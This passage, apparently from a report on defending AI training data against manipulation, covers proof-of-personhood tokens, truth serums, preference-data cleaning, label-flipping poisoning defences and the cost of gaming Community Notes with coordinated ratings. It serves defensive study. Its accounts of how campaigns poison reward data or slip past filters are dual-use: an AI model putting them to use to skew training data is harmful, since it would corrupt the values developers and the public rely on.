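Such credentials are called proof of personhood. The best-known provider, World, scans people's irises and says it has verified about 18 million people, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using the digital identity wallets that EU law requires every member state to offer. A person's wallet would prove to one issuer that a state had confirmed their identity. The issuer would then sign a limited number of tokens without seeing them, and a website could accept a token without learning whose it was. Someone with k tokens for a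 site could pose as at most k people there. This limit depends on wallets that allow each person only one pseudonym at the issuer, and such wallets are not available yet.

Because the tokens are anonymous, a site could not link two visits by the same person. A developer therefore could not ask a rater the same question again months later, or estimate the weights for each rater that the strategyproof median requires. Porcelli's design also deliberately lets people delegate their visits to a program, so a verified rater could still have a chatbot choose the answers.

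People can also rent out their credentials. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) studied Idena, a network that gave each verified person one account and one vote. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve puzzles at the same time, which made it hard for anyone to keep more than two or three accounts. The puzzles kept bots out from 2019 to 2022. But by May 2022, 23 people or groups controlled at least 40% of the accounts, often by paying members to pass the tests and hand over their keys. The rewards for taking part were as low as $2 to $14 every few weeks. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, which makes this unflattering result more credible. Proof of personhood can therefore stop a campaign from using fake people, but the campaign can still pay real people for control of their accounts.

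### Making honesty safe, or paying for it

Hired or frightened raters are real people, so checks for fake accounts won't exclude them, and a developer has to change their reasons for misreporting. Private answering helps raters who fear exposure. List experiments protect them further but need far larger samples. Neither method helps when raters lie to steer the model, because it protects them from exposure as well.

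In 2004, the behavioural scientist Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty on questions whose answers nobody can check. His method, the Bayesian truth serum, asks people for their own view and for a prediction of how others will answer. Apart from a separate reward for accurate predictions, each answer earns

score = ln(actual share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

Suppose 48% of a town say that the suffering of hens should count in farm policy, but the average prediction (a geometric mean) was 35%. Everyone who gave that answer earns ln(48/35), or about 0.32. This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. Someone who cares about hens will usually predict a higher percentage than their neighbours do, and so expects that answer to score well. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest,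 there are many respondents, and they all reason from the same starting assumptions. A payment of this kind may not outweigh a serious fear, or a larger payment from a campaign.

A related method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know the right answer expect to be outnumbered, so "no" gets more votes than predicted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy reported in 2017 that this method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. Moral questions may have no correct answer, but a developer could still use the gap between votes and predictions to detect when people misjudge their neighbours' views, as the married men in Riyadh did.

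Fake participants easily defeat this method. Suppose real people split 60–40 in favour of counting hens' suffering, and everyone correctly predicts that 40% will oppose it. If fakes make up a fifth of the sample and all oppose it, opposition reaches 52%. That is 12 points above the prediction, so the campaign's view becomes the surprisingly popular one. Developers would need to exclude fakes before using the method.

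### Tracing text to its origin

Developers don't recruit the people who write web text, so to protect a pretraining corpus they have to rely on provenance, the record of who produced a text, when, and how it reached the corpus. Once someone exposes a campaign, good records let developers remove everything it supplied. They are less useful for finding a campaign, because its wording can spread to unrelated sites, as official Chinese phrases did. Strict provenance rules would also exclude honest anonymous writers.

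Graf and colleagues suggest several defences against planted comments but tested none of them. A developer could remove readers' comments or filter them separately from the article above them. Removing all comments would block the planted ones but also discard much of what ordinary people write about public questions. A milder filter would give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

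Dataset builders could also compare archived snapshots of a page and treat comments that appeared between them as riskier. Honest readers also comment after an article appears, so this check would probably work best against sudden bursts across many sites. Website owners could help too. WordPress, a publishing program, runs 85.2% of the pages on which Graf and colleagues found comments, so stricter default settings there could protect many websites.

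Removing duplicate documents does little to keep out planted comments. When Graf and colleagues added such a filter, just as many got through, presumably because each comment sat on a different page. A developer would have to group texts by meaning, timing and likely origin instead. The Max Planck Society's summary of the warning about AI swarms recommends looking for statistically unlikely consensus. The developer could then count texts with a common origin as a few voices rather than thousands. This would work against fabricated authors and real people who post a script without believing it, but it would also reduce the weight of sincere supporters who share a slogan.

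### Cleaning preference data

Developers can also search for suspicious ratings automatically. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of doing so. The best method deleted a comparison if more than half of six public reward models disagreed with its label. On all four datasets, training on the remaining comparisons produced answers that a separate reward model scored higher. On a dataset about safety, the average score rose from 6.3 to 8.5. Reversing the suspect labels instead of deleting the comparisons lowered the score to 3.2. One reason may be that many of the suspect comparisons involved vague questions, which no label could fix.

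These were ordinary noisy datasets, not ones a campaign had manipulated. Since nobody knew which labels were wrong, Yeh and Li could not measure how many bad labels the method missed or how many good ones it deleted.

On a disputed moral question, this kind of cleaning could do more damage than a campaign. Suppose raters honestly split 60–40, and all six reward models have learned the majority's view. They would reject every minority label, and only the majority's labels would remain in the dataset. The benchmark scores would not reveal this loss, because they also come from a model that may have learned the same view.

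Yang and colleagues propose a defence that trims the most influential comparisons without judging who is right. They tested it after flipping 30% of 160,000 labels, and measured how far the result was from a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the false labels were concentrated on the most influential comparisons, trimming cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular outcome, it cut the distance by only 9.3% compared with an otherwise identical method that kept all the data.

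A developer has to guess in advance how many labels might be false, and the guarantee fails if the guess is too low. When few labels are false, trimming can do more harm than the attack.

### Agreement between opponents

When developers combine the cleaned data, they can cap how much each account, website or recruiter contributes. A campaign can evade the cap by spreading its contributions across many of them, and the cap also reduces the influence of large honest organisations. Using the median limits the effect of extreme answers, but a campaign can still shift it by submitting many answers.

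Bridging rules reward agreement among people who usually disagree. The largest test is Community Notes on X, where users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain how the core of the system predicts each rating:

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's position × note's slant)

The system estimates all these quantities from past ratings. For a single note, this amounts to plotting its ratings by the raters' positions, drawing a line through them, and reading the line's height in the middle. X normally publishes a note only if its score exceeds 0.40.

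Suppose 900 raters at position −0.5 approve a note (1) and 100 raters at +0.5 reject it (0). The plain average is 0.9. The line through these ratings falls from 1 at −0.5 to 0 at +0.5 and passes through 0.5 at position 0, as it would with 500 raters on each side. This example leaves out the corrections for leniency and a penalty on large values. Extra votes from one camp therefore don't help a note, whether they come from fake accounts or real people.

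A campaign can respond by pretending to be in both camps, because an account's position depends only on how it has voted. Using data from X, Selvam and colleagues calculated that up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could be pushed over the threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings each. This would cost about $30 a note, mostly for phone plans to verify the accounts. None of the notes with the lowest scores could be promoted so cheaply. The calculation covers only the core algorithm, and X also runs separate checks for accounts that vote together.

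In response, X began calculating a second score from ratings it had requested. If the two scores differ too much, the note stays hidden. If X asked a random 1% of raters, a campaign would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to roughly $3,000. Selvam and colleagues derive this increase from their cost model and don't report how well the check works in practice. Four of them work on Community Notes at xAI.

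Campaigns can also use a bridging rule to block views they dislike. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which some raters marked down helpful notes with a particular slant. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, they suppressed every such note without affecting the others. When the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could be enough. A filter removes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but in a related test it stopped working once about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, because those raters had begun to decide the verdicts.

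Bridging can block many helpful notes even when every rater is honest. In the simulations, between about 30% and more than 80% of helpful notes never appeared, depending on how the raters behaved. Only 1.3% were lost in a smaller test where every rater judged every note, so a developer might reduce the losses by collecting more ratings per question. On X itself, 8.3% of submitted notes have been published, after an average delay of 26 hours.

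For moral questions, the larger drawback of a bridging rule is that it gives each camp a veto. If slaveholders had counted as one of the camps, the rule would have kept opposition to slavery out of the dataset. The veto also blocks a campaign that has persuaded only one camp, but not one that has persuaded people in both.

### Checks on the finished model

Auditors can ask a trained model the same questions in several languages, as Waight and colleagues did. This is cheap, and if a campaign worked mainly in one language, differences between the answers can reveal the effect of fakes, fear or persuasion. They can't show which language gives the better answer.

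A protected reference sample is a better standard. The developer surveys a verified random sample, keeps its answers out of training, and compares them with the ratings or with the reward model's predictions. The assistant's own answers are less suitable for this comparison because it may give the majority's answer nearly every time. With 500 people, each question has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so a developer who checks 100 questions should expect about five false alarms. To avoid nearly all of them, the developer would have to ignore differences below about 8 points, but a difference that small can reverse a narrow majority. The sample also has to be renewed as opinions change, and a campaign that learned who was in it could target those people.

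Finally, a developer can write principles that ratings cannot override. If one principle forbids false claims about injuries from cages, an answer that makes such a claim fails no matter how many raters like it. This protects against fabricated, insincere and persuaded raters on the questions the principle covers. Later training must also be consistent with the principle, since a few contrary examples largely undid the charter in the experiment by Baines and colleagues. But fixed principles can preserve a mistake, and they give a campaign a good reason to lobby the few people who write them.

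### Following 10,000 ratings through the checks

Suppose a developer asks each of 10,000 accounts to choose the better of two answers. Answer A considers the suffering of hens, and answer B ignores it. Of the 8,000 honest raters, 60% choose A, the same share as among the public. The other 2,000 accounts belong to one hidden group, and all choose B.

Each rating comes with a short written reason, and deduplication removes ratings whose reasons are copies. This removes 500 ratings from the hidden group, but also 100 from honest supporters of A who used a sentence suggested by an animal charity. The developer then allows at most 20 ratings from each website that recruited raters. The group's remaining 1,500 ratings came through 30 websites, 50 from each, so this limit reduces them to 600. It removes no ratings from honest websites, because none supplied more than 20.

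| Step | Ratings for A | Ratings for B | Share for A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 4,800 | 5,200 | 48% | 12 points |
| After deduplication | 4,700 | 4,700 | 50% | 10 points |
| After the cap | 4,700 | 3,800 | 55.3% | 4.7 points |
| Separate verified sample of 500 | About 300 | About 200 | About 60% | Random, usually within 4.3 points |

The cap worked only because the group used too few websites. If the group had used 75 websites, with 20 ratings from each, it would have lost nothing, and the result would have stayed at 50%.

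The verified sample removes the bias because the developer draws it from the whole public. Suppose the developer instead picked 500 of the original 10,000 raters and checked their identities. The check would exclude the 2,000 if they were invented, but if they were real people, they would pass and make up about 100 of the 500, and the share for A would return to 48%.

### Who controls the filters

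In the example, deduplication excluded 100 honest people because they had organised. The loss can be much larger. A rule against organised responses would have removed more than 99% of the replies to the British consultation on plain cigarette packaging. Small minorities are especially at risk because they often need to organise to be heard, and because filters may treat unusual opinions as errors.

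Whoever sets the filters gains much of the power that the campaigners wanted. An egg producers' association would not need fake raters if it could persuade a developer to classify the animal charity's supporters as a coordinated campaign. A developer could also do this unprompted, and outsiders who saw only the cleaned dataset would not know.

This objection is very strong against filters that judge opinions, such as a vote among reward models. It is weaker against random selection and limits on accounts, because neither requires anyone to decide which views look suspicious. But someone still has to choose the population and word the questions.

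Developers can reduce the danger by announcing rules before they see the data, lowering the weight of suspect material instead of deleting it, and reporting how much they removed from each side. Openness can also help attackers. Selvam and colleagues found weaknesses in Community Notes using the code and ratings that X publishes, and an attacker could use the same material to plan a campaign.

### Why persuaded people pass

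Now suppose there is no hidden group, but the egg producers' films have persuaded a fifth of A's supporters across the country, so the public splits 48–52. A developer who collects 10,000 ratings gets about 4,800 for A, the same total as before.

This time the checks find nothing. The raters are real people with one account each. They mean what they say, so privacy and truth serums don't change their answers. They write their own reasons and come from many places, so deduplication and caps hardly affect their ratings. The verified sample of 500 also shows about 48% for A, because the ratings accurately reflect what the public now thinks.

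A current reference sample would expose the campaign only if the films had reached the raters but not the wider public. The sample would then show 60% while the ratings showed 48%. A sample from before the films would show that opinion had changed, but the developer would still have to judge whether the change was legitimate.

The best remaining check is to give raters counterarguments and see whether they keep their new view. But the developer must choose which counterarguments they hear, and so gets a chance to persuade them too.
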